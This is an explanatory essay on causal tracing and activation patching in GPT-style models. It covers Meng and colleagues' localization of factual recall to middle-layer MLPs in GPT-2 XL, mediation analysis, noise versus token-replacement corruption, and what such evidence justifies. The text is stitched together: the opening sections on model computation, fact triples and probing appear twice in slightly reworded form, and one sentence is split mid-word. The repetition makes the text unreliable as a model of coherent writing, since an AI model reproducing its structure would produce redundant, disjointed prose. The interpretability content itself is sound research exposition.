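# Causal tracing of factual recall in GPT-style models, and how much confidence its evidence justifies

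## What is traced, and what might be claimed from it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, an experimental method for finding which of a language model's internal states matter when it completes a factual sentence. The experimenter damages the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, restores one internal state from an undamaged run, and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training), and concluded that models of this type recall facts through particular modules in their middle layers. Whether the experiment supports that conclusion depends on how the conclusion is interpreted, and distinguishing the possible interpretations requires knowing what the model computes.

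### From the prompt to the prediction

A GPT-style model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a probability for every possible next token. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the expected next token is "Seattle". Common words are usually one token, while rarer words may take two or more. If "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", the prompt has seven tokens, and the last token of the subject's name is "le".

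Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. Most current models introduce position later, inside the attention step, as explained in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to study and change model internals.

The embedding is the starting value of a running sum. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each layer adds two vectors to the sum at every token position. For a single position the update is:

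h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(0) is the embedding. The layer's attention module produces a(l), and its MLP (multilayer perceptron, often called a feed-forward network) produces m(l). Seven tokens and 48 layers give a grid of 336 hidden states, not counting the embeddings, with a row for each token and a column for each layer.

Attention moves information between positions. At "downtown", the attention module computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned rule for setting the weights and selecting what to copy. Attention cannot use information from later positions, so the state at "Needle" cannot depend on "downtown".

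The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming state by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Zhang and colleagues describe a common reading of this as a lookup, in which the first matrix detects a pattern (the "key") and the second writes out the associated information (the "value"). In GPT-2, the MLP receives the state after attention has added its output. GPT-J, a later model on which Meng and colleagues also ran traces, computes attention and the MLP in parallel.

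The prediction comes from a single cell of the grid, the last token's hidden state after the last layer. Since MLPs don't move information between positions, whatever the model uses from the subject's name has to reach that cell through attention. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final state equals the embedding at that position plus all the attention and MLP contributions there. Zhang and colleagues regard this additive structure as critical for analysis because it lets researchers split a prediction into the contributions of separate components. But those contributions are not independent. Changing m(5) changes the input to every later module that draws on the altered sum, and so changes later contributions too. An experiment that alters one term therefore measures that term together with everything downstream that responds to it.

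The matrices are weights, which stay the same for every prompt once training ends. Hidden states and module outputs are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. Causal tracing intervenes only on activations.

### What counts as a fact

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In their running example, s is the Space Needle, r is being in the downtown of a city, and o is Seattle. The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the model counts as recalling the fact if it predicts the object.

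At the last token of "Space Needle", the model has processed only "The Space Needle". The relation comes later, and attention at that position cannot use later tokens. Any information about Seattle in the hidden states there would therefore be the same if the rest of the sentence were about the architect instead.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, for their experiments. Each record pairs a true triple with a false object and includes rewordings of the prompt and prompts about similar subjects.

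### Why probes were not enough

The older way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, place the boom in this work between 2016 and 2019. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a second, usually much smaller model. The researcher runs many texts through the unchanged language model, collects the hidden states at some layer, and trains the probe, a classifier, to predict a property of the text from them. For facts, one might collect the states at the last token of several thousand landmark names and train a probe to name each landmark's city. If the probe also does well on landmarks outside its training set, the states contain information about the city.

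It is less clear what follows from that, and Belinkov reviews several reasons for caution. Hewitt and Liang had probes predict random labels, which a probe can only do by memorizing them. Linear probes did much worse on random labels than on real ones, but nonlinear probes tended to do only slightly worse, so their high accuracy may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model's states contained. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, making it useless for the task, and found that probes could still recover it.

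Even when a probe reads the states correctly, the model may not use what the probe finds. To test this, Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, then edited the hidden states to remove the directions the probes relied on, repeating this until little of the property remained. High probe accuracy before the removal was not reliably followed by a large drop in the model's word prediction performance. Giulianelli and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement. I don't think these results conflict, since a model may use some decodable properties and not others. Both studies had to change the hidden states to find out whether the model used the property.

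## What is traced, and what might be claimed from it

Causal tracing is an experimental method for finding which of a language model's internal states matter when the model completes a factual sentence. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The experimenter damages the input so that the model loses the right answer, restores one internal state from an undamaged run, and measures how much of the answer returns. Meng and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and concluded that models of this type recall facts through particular modules in their middle layers. Whether the experiment supports that conclusion depends on how the conclusion is interpreted, and understanding the possible interpretations requires knowing what the model computes.

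### From the prompt to the prediction

A GPT-style model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token in that vocabulary a probability of coming next. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the expected next token is "Seattle". Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words may be split into two or more. If "Needle" splits into "Need" and "le", the prompt has seven tokens, and the last token of the subject's name is "le".

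Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position in the text. Most current models bring in position later, inside the attention step, as explained in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to study and change model internals.

The embedding is the starting value of a running sum. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, and each layer adds two vectors to the sum at every token position. For a single position the update is:

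h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(0) is the embedding. The term a(l) comes from the layer's attention module, and m(l) comes from its MLP (multilayer perceptron, often called a feed-forward network). Seven tokens and 48 layers give 336 hidden states, not counting the embeddings. They form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer.

Attention moves information between positions. At "downtown", the attention module computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, then adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Several units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own learned rule for setting the weights and selecting what to copy. No position receives information from later ones, so the state at "Needle" cannot depend on the word "downtown".

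The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming state by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Zhang and colleagues say this is commonly interpreted as a lookup, in which the first matrix detects a pattern (the "key") and the second outputs the information associated with it (the "value"). In GPT-2, the MLP receives the state after attention has added its output. GPT-J, which Meng and colleagues also traced, computes attention and the MLP in parallel.

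The model makes its prediction from a single cell of the grid, the last token's hidden state after the last layer. MLPs never move information between positions, so whatever the model uses from the subject's name has to reach that cell through attention. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so the final state equals the embedding at that position plus all the attention and MLP contributions there. Zhang and colleagues regard this additive structure as critical for analysis, because it lets researchers split a prediction into the contributions of separate components. But changing m(5) changes the input to every later module that draws on the altered sum, so later contributions change as well. An experiment that alters one term therefore measures the combined effect of that term and the later changes it causes.

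The matrices are weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Hidden states and module outputs are activations, which the model computes for each prompt. Causal tracing intervenes on activations and does not change the weights.

### What counts as a fact

Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. In their running example, s is the Space Needle, r is being in the downtown of a city, and o is Seattle. The prompt contains the subject and the relation, and the model counts as recalling the fact if it predicts the object.

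At the last token of "Space Needle", the model has processed only "The Space Needle". It cannot attend to the relation, which comes later in the sentence. Any information about Seattle in the hidden states at that position would therefore be the same if the sentence went on to ask for the architect.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record pairs a true triple with a false object and includes rewordings of the prompt, as well as prompts about similar subjects.

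### From probes to interventions

The older way to find out what a hidden state contains is to train a probe on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, places the boom in this work between 2016 and 2019. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a second model, often a very simple one. The researcher runs many texts through the unchanged language model, collects the hidden states at some layer, and trains the probe to predict a property of the text from those states. For facts, one might collect the states at the last token of several thousand landmark names and train the probe to name the city each landmark is in. If the probe also does well on landmarks outside its training set, the states contain information about the city.

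Belinkov reviews several results that make it hard to conclude much more than that. Hewitt and Liang had probes predict random labels, a task they could only solve by memorizing. Linear probes did much worse on random labels than on real ones, but the gap tended to be small for nonlinear probes, so their high accuracy may come from the probes' own learning. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, and probes could still recover the property even though it was useless for the task.

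A probe can correctly read a property from a model's hidden states without showing whether the model uses that property. To test this, Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, deleted the directions the probes relied on from the hidden states, and repeated the process. Removing a property that the probes had decoded accurately did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. Giulianelli and colleagues got a more encouraging result. They used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a model's hidden states, and the model then did better on sentences that test agreement. The two findings are compatible, since a model may use some decodable properties and not others, but both required intervening on the hidden states.

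*What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this limit on probing as well established. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places it within the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A go with B?), followed by intervention (does changing A change B?) and then counterfactuals (in this very case, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. A probe provides evidence on the first rung, and overwriting a hidden state and observing the output provides evidence on the second.

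### Total, direct and indirect effects

The intervention in causal tracing comes from mediation analysis, which deals with causes that work through intermediate variables. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the definitions, with a medical example. A drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, the mediator, which may also act on the disease or change how well the drug works. Suppose that a patient takes aspirin only if given the drug, and that the chances of recovery (the numbers are invented) are as follows.

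| Drug | Aspirin | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20% |
| No | Yes | 30% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% |

The total effect is the difference between the patient's scores with and without the drug when aspirin use follows as it naturally would, or 70 − 20 = 50 points. The direct effect is the difference the drug makes when the patient takes no aspirin, as in the untreated case, or 40 − 20 = 20 points. The indirect effect is the difference made by the aspirin the patient would have taken under treatment when the drug itself is withheld, or 30 − 20 = 10 points. Causal tracing borrows the indirect effect, in which the mediator (here, aspirin) takes the value it would have had under a treatment the patient never received.

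The direct and indirect effects add up to 30 points, but the total effect is 50. The other 20 points appear only when the drug and aspirin are present together. Pearl showed that the total effect equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects in linear systems. In general, it equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change takes the drug away from a patient who keeps taking the aspirin, so the total effect is 10 − (30 − 70) = 50.

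Pearl also describes a patient for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The direct effect is then zero. If aspirin does nothing by itself, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment works. The same can happen inside language models because they are nonlinear. A state may have a small indirect effect and still be necessary in combination with others.

These quantities are hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), who brought mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, pointed out that researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt under any intervention they choose.

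Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2. In their worked example, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of about 3.1% and "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here about 92.6. The mediators are neurons (single entries of the model's internal vectors) or attention heads. To get a neuron's indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man".

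On one set of test sentences, intervening on 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 matched the effect of intervening on all of them. An untrained copy of the model showed almost no total effect, so the architecture alone does not explain the bias. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects came close to adding up to the total, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. Pearl's result does not guarantee that this will happen elsewhere.

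Meng and colleagues kept this scheme but compared a damaged subject with an intact one, instead of "nurse" with "man", and measured the probability of the correct object. The indirect effect of a hidden state is how much that probability rises when the state is restored to its undamaged value while the subject stays damaged. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a model with spoken input in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, and they note that this kind of analysis is also called activation patching. Activation patching is the general technique of copying an internal state from one run into another, and causal tracing is one variant of it.

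### Four kinds of claim

Suppose an experimenter tracing the Space Needle prompt damages the subject, and restoring the hidden state at the last subject token in some middle layer brings back "Seattle". What can the experimenter claim from this?

The most modest option is a mediation claim, which is that restoring a given state raised the probability of "Seattle" by a certain number of points. This claim is limited to the way the prompt was damaged, the measure and the set of prompts used. Joshi and colleagues similarly describe interventions as supporting claims about the effect of an edit on a chosen measure over a set of prompts.

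A localization claim adds that the effect is concentrated in a few layers, modules or token positions. Supporting it requires comparing the grid cell where restoration did a lot with those where it did little. Two experimenters could therefore agree on every mediation claim about a given state and still disagree about localization, because one had tested more of the alternatives. Meng and colleagues' hypothesis is local in three respects: the type of module (the MLP), the range of layers (the middle ones) and the token (the subject's last).

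A claim about storage concerns the model's weights rather than its activations. The hidden state at the last subject token exists only while the model processes the prompt. To say that the model stores the fact at a given place is to say that the weights there hold the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, whether or not the model is processing a prompt. Those weights could be in the same place as the hidden state that carries the answer, but they could also be in much earlier layers, since a hidden state is a running sum and may contain what those layers added.

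A mechanism claim is an account of how the model gets from the prompt to the answer, including which part acts first, what it takes in, what it does with that input, and where the result goes. In the mechanism Meng and colleagues propose, middle-layer MLPs receive a state that encodes the subject and add properties of the subject memorized in training. These additions accumulate over several layers, and attention in the higher layers then copies the total to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. They also conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. After a second set of experiments, in which they edited the weights, they wrote that the evidence suggested an accurate understanding of how GPT stores facts as well as where.

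## Running a causal trace, step by step

A causal trace uses three kinds of run on the same prompt: a clean run with the subject intact, a corrupted run with the subject damaged, and a restoration run, which is a corrupted run with one hidden state restored from the clean run. Meng and colleagues combine them as follows.

1. Choose a prompt that the model completes correctly, and mark the tokens that make up the subject.
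2. Run the model on the prompt. Save the hidden state at every token and layer, and record the probability of the correct object, P(o).
3. Run the model again, adding random noise to the embedding of every subject token before the first layer. Record the new probability of the same object, P\*(o).
4. Repeat step 3 with the same noise, but at one token i and one layer l, overwrite the hidden state with the one saved in step 2. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual. Record the probability, P\*(o; i, l).
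5. Repeat step 4 for every token and every layer.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for ten samples of noise and average the results, then average over many prompts.

Two subtractions turn these probabilities into effects:

TE = P(o) − P\*(o)

IE(i, l) = P\*(o; i, l) − P\*(o)

The total effect (TE) is the drop in the correct answer's probability caused by the corruption, and the indirect effect (IE) is the part of that drop recovered by restoring the state at token i and layer l. Meng and colleagues found the direct effect noisy and uninformative and don't report it.

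The noise is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, sets the noise for GPT-2 XL at 0.1, but three standard deviations is about 0.135, according to the code in a later reimplementation. Both versions of the paper report the same average probability after corruption, 8.47%, so one of the two descriptions probably doesn't match the experiment behind that figure. Anyone repeating the experiment should record the actual number they use.

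### One prompt

Arora (2023) reimplements causal tracing in *Causal Tracing (ROME)*, a notebook that traces the Space Needle prompt in GPT-2 XL. In the clean run, "Seattle" has a probability of 97.6%. Arora then adds a single sample of noise to the four subject tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le"), and the probability drops to 2.6%. This drop of 95 percentage points is the total effect for this prompt.

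In the corrupted run, the two most probable tokens are "Los" and "San", followed by "Seattle", then Toronto, Chicago and Houston. The noise has removed most of the evidence about which landmark the sentence describes, but the model still predicts a city because the words "is in downtown" are intact. The trace therefore detects states that carry information about the subject. A state that only indicates that the answer is a city might not show up, because the corrupted run already has that information.

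With seven tokens and 48 layers, the full grid takes 336 restoration runs for each sample of noise. Arora also traces the MLP outputs and the attention outputs, which triples the number of runs. According to a comment in the notebook, the job should take under a minute on an ordinary graphics card. Meng and colleagues' code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, includes a notebook that users can adapt to trace any statement.

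Some cells in the grid have known values, so they can be used to check the code. Restoring the last token's hidden state after the last layer must bring back the clean probability exactly, since the model predicts from that state alone. Restoring any other token's state after the last layer must leave the corrupted probability unchanged, because no attention module remains to move the information to the last token. Restoring the state of a token before the subject must also change nothing, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the noise never reached it. A trace that fails any of these checks has a bug, perhaps an off-by-one error in the layers or noise on the wrong tokens.

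### Averages over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues took facts and sentence templates from CounterFact and had GPT-2 XL continue each one, always choosing the most probable next token. They counted the model as "knowing" a fact if the correct object appeared in the text before any other capitalized word. They kept those texts and cut each one off just before the object to make a prompt. They then sampled 1,000 of these prompts and averaged their main results over them.

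This standard is fairly weak. The correct object has an average probability of only 27.0% in the clean runs, so the model is typically far less certain than it is about the Space Needle. Effects are measured in percentage points, so a prompt whose clean probability is 10% can lose at most 10 points, while the Space Needle prompt loses 95. Prompts that the model completes confidently therefore have the most influence on where the average effect appears.

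Corruption lowers the average probability from 27.0% to 8.47%. Meng and colleagues report this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6 points; subtraction gives 18.53, and rounding could explain the difference. When they restored hidden states one at a time, the recoveries clustered at two sites. The late site is in the final layers at the last token of the prompt. They called it unsurprising, and a strong effect there is almost guaranteed because the model is about to make its prediction. The early site, which they called a new discovery, is in the middle layers at the last subject token.

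Restoring a single vector at the early site, the hidden state after layer 15, recovers 8.7 points on average, or 47% of the total effect. It does so even though the noise still affects the other subject tokens and everything computed from them. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the sixteenth of 48.

The model's structure suggests two reasons why the restoration does not recover the other half. By layer 15, attention in 16 layers has already carried information from the damaged name to the words after the subject, and the restoration comes too late to change that. Attention in later layers can also read from the damaged states at the other subject tokens.

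### Separating MLPs from attention

The hidden state after layer 15 is the sum of the token's embedding and all the attention and MLP outputs from the first 16 layers at that token, so restoring it restores all of them together. To find out which type of module matters, Meng and colleagues restored the modules' outputs instead.

Restoring the output of one MLP or one attention module had a generally negligible effect. They took this to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers, and they switched to restoring ten adjacent layers at a time. The window around a given layer runs from four layers below it to five above, with fewer at the edges of the model. (Arora's code takes five below and four above, so the layer labels on the two sets of plots differ by one.)

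Restoring a window of MLP layers at the last subject token recovers up to 6.6 points of probability, with the peak at the window centred on layer 17 (layers 13 to 22). Restoring attention at the same token recovers only 1.6 points. Attention has a much larger effect at the last token of the prompt, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 raises the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted run.

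| Restored in the corrupted run | Average gain (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs, last subject token | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs, last subject token | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs, last token of the prompt | 8.0 | 43% |

The comparison between MLPs and attention at the last subject token is the main evidence that MLPs dominate the early site. The comparison is fair in that both windows have ten layers, but it doesn't single out any one of those layers. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the ten-layer restorations, noting that the effect is spread over several consecutive MLPs. Whether ten is a sensible width is a separate question, which comes up again when choosing the settings.

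### Why the shares do not add up

The four shares in the table add up to 134%, and including more cells from the grid would raise the total. The total can exceed 100% because each indirect effect is measured in a separate experiment, and the experiments overlap. For example, the restored hidden state after layer 15 contains the clean outputs of the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, and the best MLP window restores those same outputs.

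Several states can also be on the same path. Suppose that information about Seattle passes from layer 15 to layer 16 at "le", and from there to the last token. Restoring any of these states may bring the answer back, so the same information is counted for each of them. If the shares had to total 100%, there would be nothing left for the other states, because the final state at the last token has a share of 100% by itself.

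The sum can also fall short of 100% if recall requires two states together, as in Pearl's drug example. We can therefore say that restoring the layer-15 state regains 47% of the loss, but not that this state is responsible for 47% of the recall and the other 53% happens elsewhere.

### Two numbers that do not match

The 8.7-point gain for the layer-15 state comes from the paper's main text. Added to the corrupted score of 8.47%, it implies a restored score of about 17.2%. But Appendix B.1 gives the maximum for a single hidden state as 15.0%, also around layer 15 at the last subject token, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. The published appendix repeats the 15.0% from the earlier version, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

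The appendix also gives 15.0% as the peak for MLP windows, a gain of 6.5 points, which is close to the 6.6 in the main text. Perhaps the appendix's hidden-state figure is an error or comes from an older run. If it is correct, the layer-15 state recovers about 35% of the total effect instead of 47%, roughly the same as the best MLP window. The early site would still appear, and MLPs would still have a much larger effect than attention at the last subject token. But the claim that the state recovers "almost half" of the effect holds only if the main text's figure is right.

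Meng and colleagues also report larger numbers in the appendix. Restoring the most effective single state at the last subject token gives an average maximum of 19.5%, and restoring the most effective run of MLP outputs gives 23.6%. These figures average the highest score in each prompt's grid, which may be in a different cell each time. The 8.7 and 6.6 points, by contrast, are averages at one fixed location.

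Individual facts may peak in different layers, and averaging at a fixed location hides how strong those peaks are. Averaging the best cell from each prompt shows their strength, but picking the best of many cells favours those that did well by chance, so this average overestimates the effect of restoring any chosen cell. A localization claim about layer 15 should therefore rest on the fixed-location average. For that average, Meng and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals separate the peaks at both sites from the surrounding layers. The intervals account for chance in which 1,000 prompts were drawn, but would not reveal a problem with the added noise.

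### The severing test

The window experiment showed that clean MLP outputs can partly restore the answer, but it left open whether a restored hidden state depends on later MLPs for its effect. The state might already contain all the information needed at the last token, with the later MLPs contributing nothing. Meng and colleagues tested this possibility by blocking the MLPs.

They first recorded each MLP's output at the last subject token in the corrupted run. Then they restored a clean hidden state at that token, as in an ordinary trace, but held every MLP there at its corrupted output. The attention modules could still respond to the clean state. Any remaining recovery must have come through a route that bypassed the MLPs at that token.

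They froze the MLPs at their corrupted values so that the comparison would isolate the MLPs' response to the restored state. Setting the outputs to zero would also have removed what the MLPs contribute in the corrupted run, so the two traces would have differed in more than one way.

Restoring the state after layer l overwrites the whole running sum up to that layer, so the outputs of the MLPs in layers 0 to l at that token make no difference. The gap between the ordinary and severed traces at layer l therefore comes entirely from MLPs above l.

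The gap was large for the lowest layers, whose states lost their causal effect once the MLPs were frozen. It was small for higher layers, where restoring the state worked about as well with the MLPs frozen as with them active. The MLPs that matter must therefore lie in the middle layers. Meng and colleagues saw no such transition when they severed the attention modules instead.

In the Space Needle example, a clean state from a low layer at "le" would help only because later MLPs process it. A clean state from a high layer already includes the results of that processing. Meng and colleagues describe the low-layer states as the input to a mapping that the middle MLPs compute, and the high-layer states as its output. They place the change at roughly layer 18.

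This is stronger evidence for the MLPs than the windows alone, since it shows that the effect of the low-layer states depends on the MLPs under this corruption. It is less clear what the MLPs do with those states. They may add the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, or they may only combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of one landmark. If later modules could not use the name without that representation, severing the MLPs would destroy the recovery in the second case too.

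### The localized factual association hypothesis

These results are the basis for Meng and colleagues' localized factual association hypothesis, which concerns MLPs, middle layers and the last subject token. The grid of hidden states identifies the token and a rough range of layers. The comparison of windows favours MLPs over attention, and the severing test supports the role of both the MLPs and the middle layers.

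Meng and colleagues hypothesize that MLPs recall the subject's properties and attention then copies them to the last token. They base this sequence on earlier work as well as their own. Geva and colleagues argued in 2021 that MLP layers act as key–value memories, and Elhage and colleagues described attention copying information between tokens. The traces fit the sequence, with MLP effects peaking around layer 17 at the subject and attention effects around layer 32 at the end of the prompt, but they do not establish what the attention modules copy.

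In the earlier version, Meng and colleagues associated the early site with knowing a fact and the late site with saying a word. The published hypothesis no longer depends on that contrast, and a trace of the subject's tokens could support little of it anyway.

Meng and colleagues also propose that the order of the middle layers plays no special role, and so conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. They base this proposal on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues rather than on the traces. As Meng and colleagues summarize it, swapping adjacent layers of a transformer has minimal impact on its behaviour.

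This conjecture about where one could put a fact is compatible with the finding that restoring one MLP does almost nothing, because that finding concerns how the trained model recalls a fact it already has. A model might spread its existing facts over ten layers and still be able to recall a new one from a single layer. Tracing cannot test this because it does not change the weights. Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of one MLP with a method they named ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), whose results need their own assessment.

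### Checks on noise, position and method

In the paper's appendix, Meng and colleagues tested other kinds of noise and found that the noise had to be strong. When they made its standard deviation equal to that of the token embeddings, instead of three times as large, the average total effect became very small, which left little for any restoration to recover. They also tried uniform noise within three standard deviations of zero, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings. Both produced smaller total effects than the original noise, but large enough to run a trace.

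Meng and colleagues concluded that causal tracing is robust under different noise configurations, which is reasonable for random noise. But in all of these configurations the subject no longer corresponds to any real name, so replacing the Space Needle with another landmark is a different kind of test.

In the original design, the last subject token is also the last token with noise on it. The early site might therefore appear there because restoring one clean state where the noise ends can shield everything that follows, rather than because of anything specific to the end of the name. To test this, Meng and colleagues also added noise to the token after the subject. If the early site depended on where the noise ended, it should have moved one token to the right.

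The effect stayed at the last subject token, and the MLPs there still had pronounced effects. These were somewhat smaller, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the model losing some of its ability to read the relation. This is probably their most useful check, because it tests a specific rival explanation that predicted a different result. In some individual traces, though, the decisive token is elsewhere in the name.

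The appendix also compares causal tracing with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a state changed slightly, and integrated gradients adds up these gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual state. Meng and colleagues applied the method to hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs for the same prompts. The resulting maps were scattered and highlighted neither the last subject token nor the middle-layer MLPs.

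They concluded that causal tracing is more informative than integrated gradients. Its results are clearer, but they could still be wrong, and there is no known answer against which to judge the two methods. The comparison does show that the early site does not appear under every reasonable way of scoring internal states. Integrated gradients respond to small changes, while a restoration replaces a whole vector, so the two methods may be measuring different things.

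### Other models

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on two larger models from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters and 44 layers. They rescaled the noise to match the size of each model's embeddings, using 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX. They reused the GPT-2 XL prompts but, for each model, dropped those for which it predicted a different object.

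Both models showed the same overall pattern, with MLPs playing a large role at an early site on the last subject token and attention dominating at the last token of the prompt. Two smaller versions of GPT-2 broadly showed it too, although the layers with the strongest effects differed from model to model. A new trace therefore has to cover the whole grid, because the layers found in GPT-2 XL can't be used to choose where to look in another model.

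In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers at the last subject token had a more noticeable effect than in GPT-2 XL. Meng and colleagues suggest that these two models, which have fewer layers, may have to gather the parts of the subject's name within one or two layers. If so, early attention prepares the input for the MLPs, and the hypothesis needs no change. But they also say that attention weights may play a larger part in storing factual associations in these models, in which case MLPs would not be the only place to look for a fact.

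## Choosing the corruption, the measure and the window

Repeating Meng and colleagues' causal trace requires choosing how to corrupt the subject of the prompt, how to score the answer, and how many layers to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied all three in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and found that each can change where an effect appears to be.

For factual recall they worked mainly with GPT-2 XL and built PairedFacts, a set of 145 pairs of prompts selected from Meng and colleagues' data. The two prompts in a pair have the same number of tokens but different answers. One pair is about the cities where the Eiffel Tower and Kinkakuji Temple are located. Each prompt is used once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gives the right token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts, according to the appendix (the main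 text gives the same number as the model's accuracy). The average in Meng and colleagues' experiment was 27.0%, so gains in percentage points are not directly comparable between the two papers.

### Noise corruption or token replacement

Noise corruption needs only one prompt and works on a subject of any length. Token replacement needs a second subject with the same number of tokens, such as Kinkakuji Temple for the Eiffel Tower, but the corrupted prompt is ordinary text with its own definite answer.

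Zhang and Nanda compared the two by restoring five adjacent MLP outputs at the last subject token. Under noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues found theirs. Under token replacement the peak was hardly visible, whichever way they scored the answer. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher under noise. (Effects in the first three layers were also large, but Zhang and Nanda set these aside because GPT-2's first MLP strongly influences the output on any task.)

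The localization claim about middle-layer MLPs therefore depends heavily on how Meng and colleagues chose to corrupt the prompt. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory or overly inflated, and they report a case with the opposite pattern. When they traced single MLPs in GPT-J on addition and subtraction problems, the effects were up to four times more concentrated under token replacement than under noise. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

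They suspect that noise disrupts the model by producing off-distribution states, and their evidence comes from another task and a smaller model. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already identified attention heads that perform this task, including three "name movers", which attend from the last token to a name and copy it.

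On clean prompts, the name movers place an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name, "Mary". Token replacement changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The name movers then show the same pattern with the names switched. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

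This split could be reasonable behaviour rather than a breakdown, since a model that cannot tell which name occurred twice has little reason to prefer either. A follow-up experiment gives better evidence of a breakdown. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which largely direct the name movers. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, this brought the score to 1.04 under token replacement, a complete recovery, but only to 0.49 under noise. If noise had merely removed the information about the repeated name, restoring the heads that supply it should have worked about equally well in both cases. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes. They call this evidence tentative, and it does not show that noise has the same effect when GPT-2 XL recalls a fact.

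### What a replacement subject can reveal

Part of the gap between the two methods may come from what each can detect, rather than from disruption. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a trace finds only components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. If "Joe Biden" replaces "Angela Merkel" in a prompt that ends "is the leader of", the trace can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses components that recognize a political leader or lead the model to expect a country, because these behave the same way in both runs.

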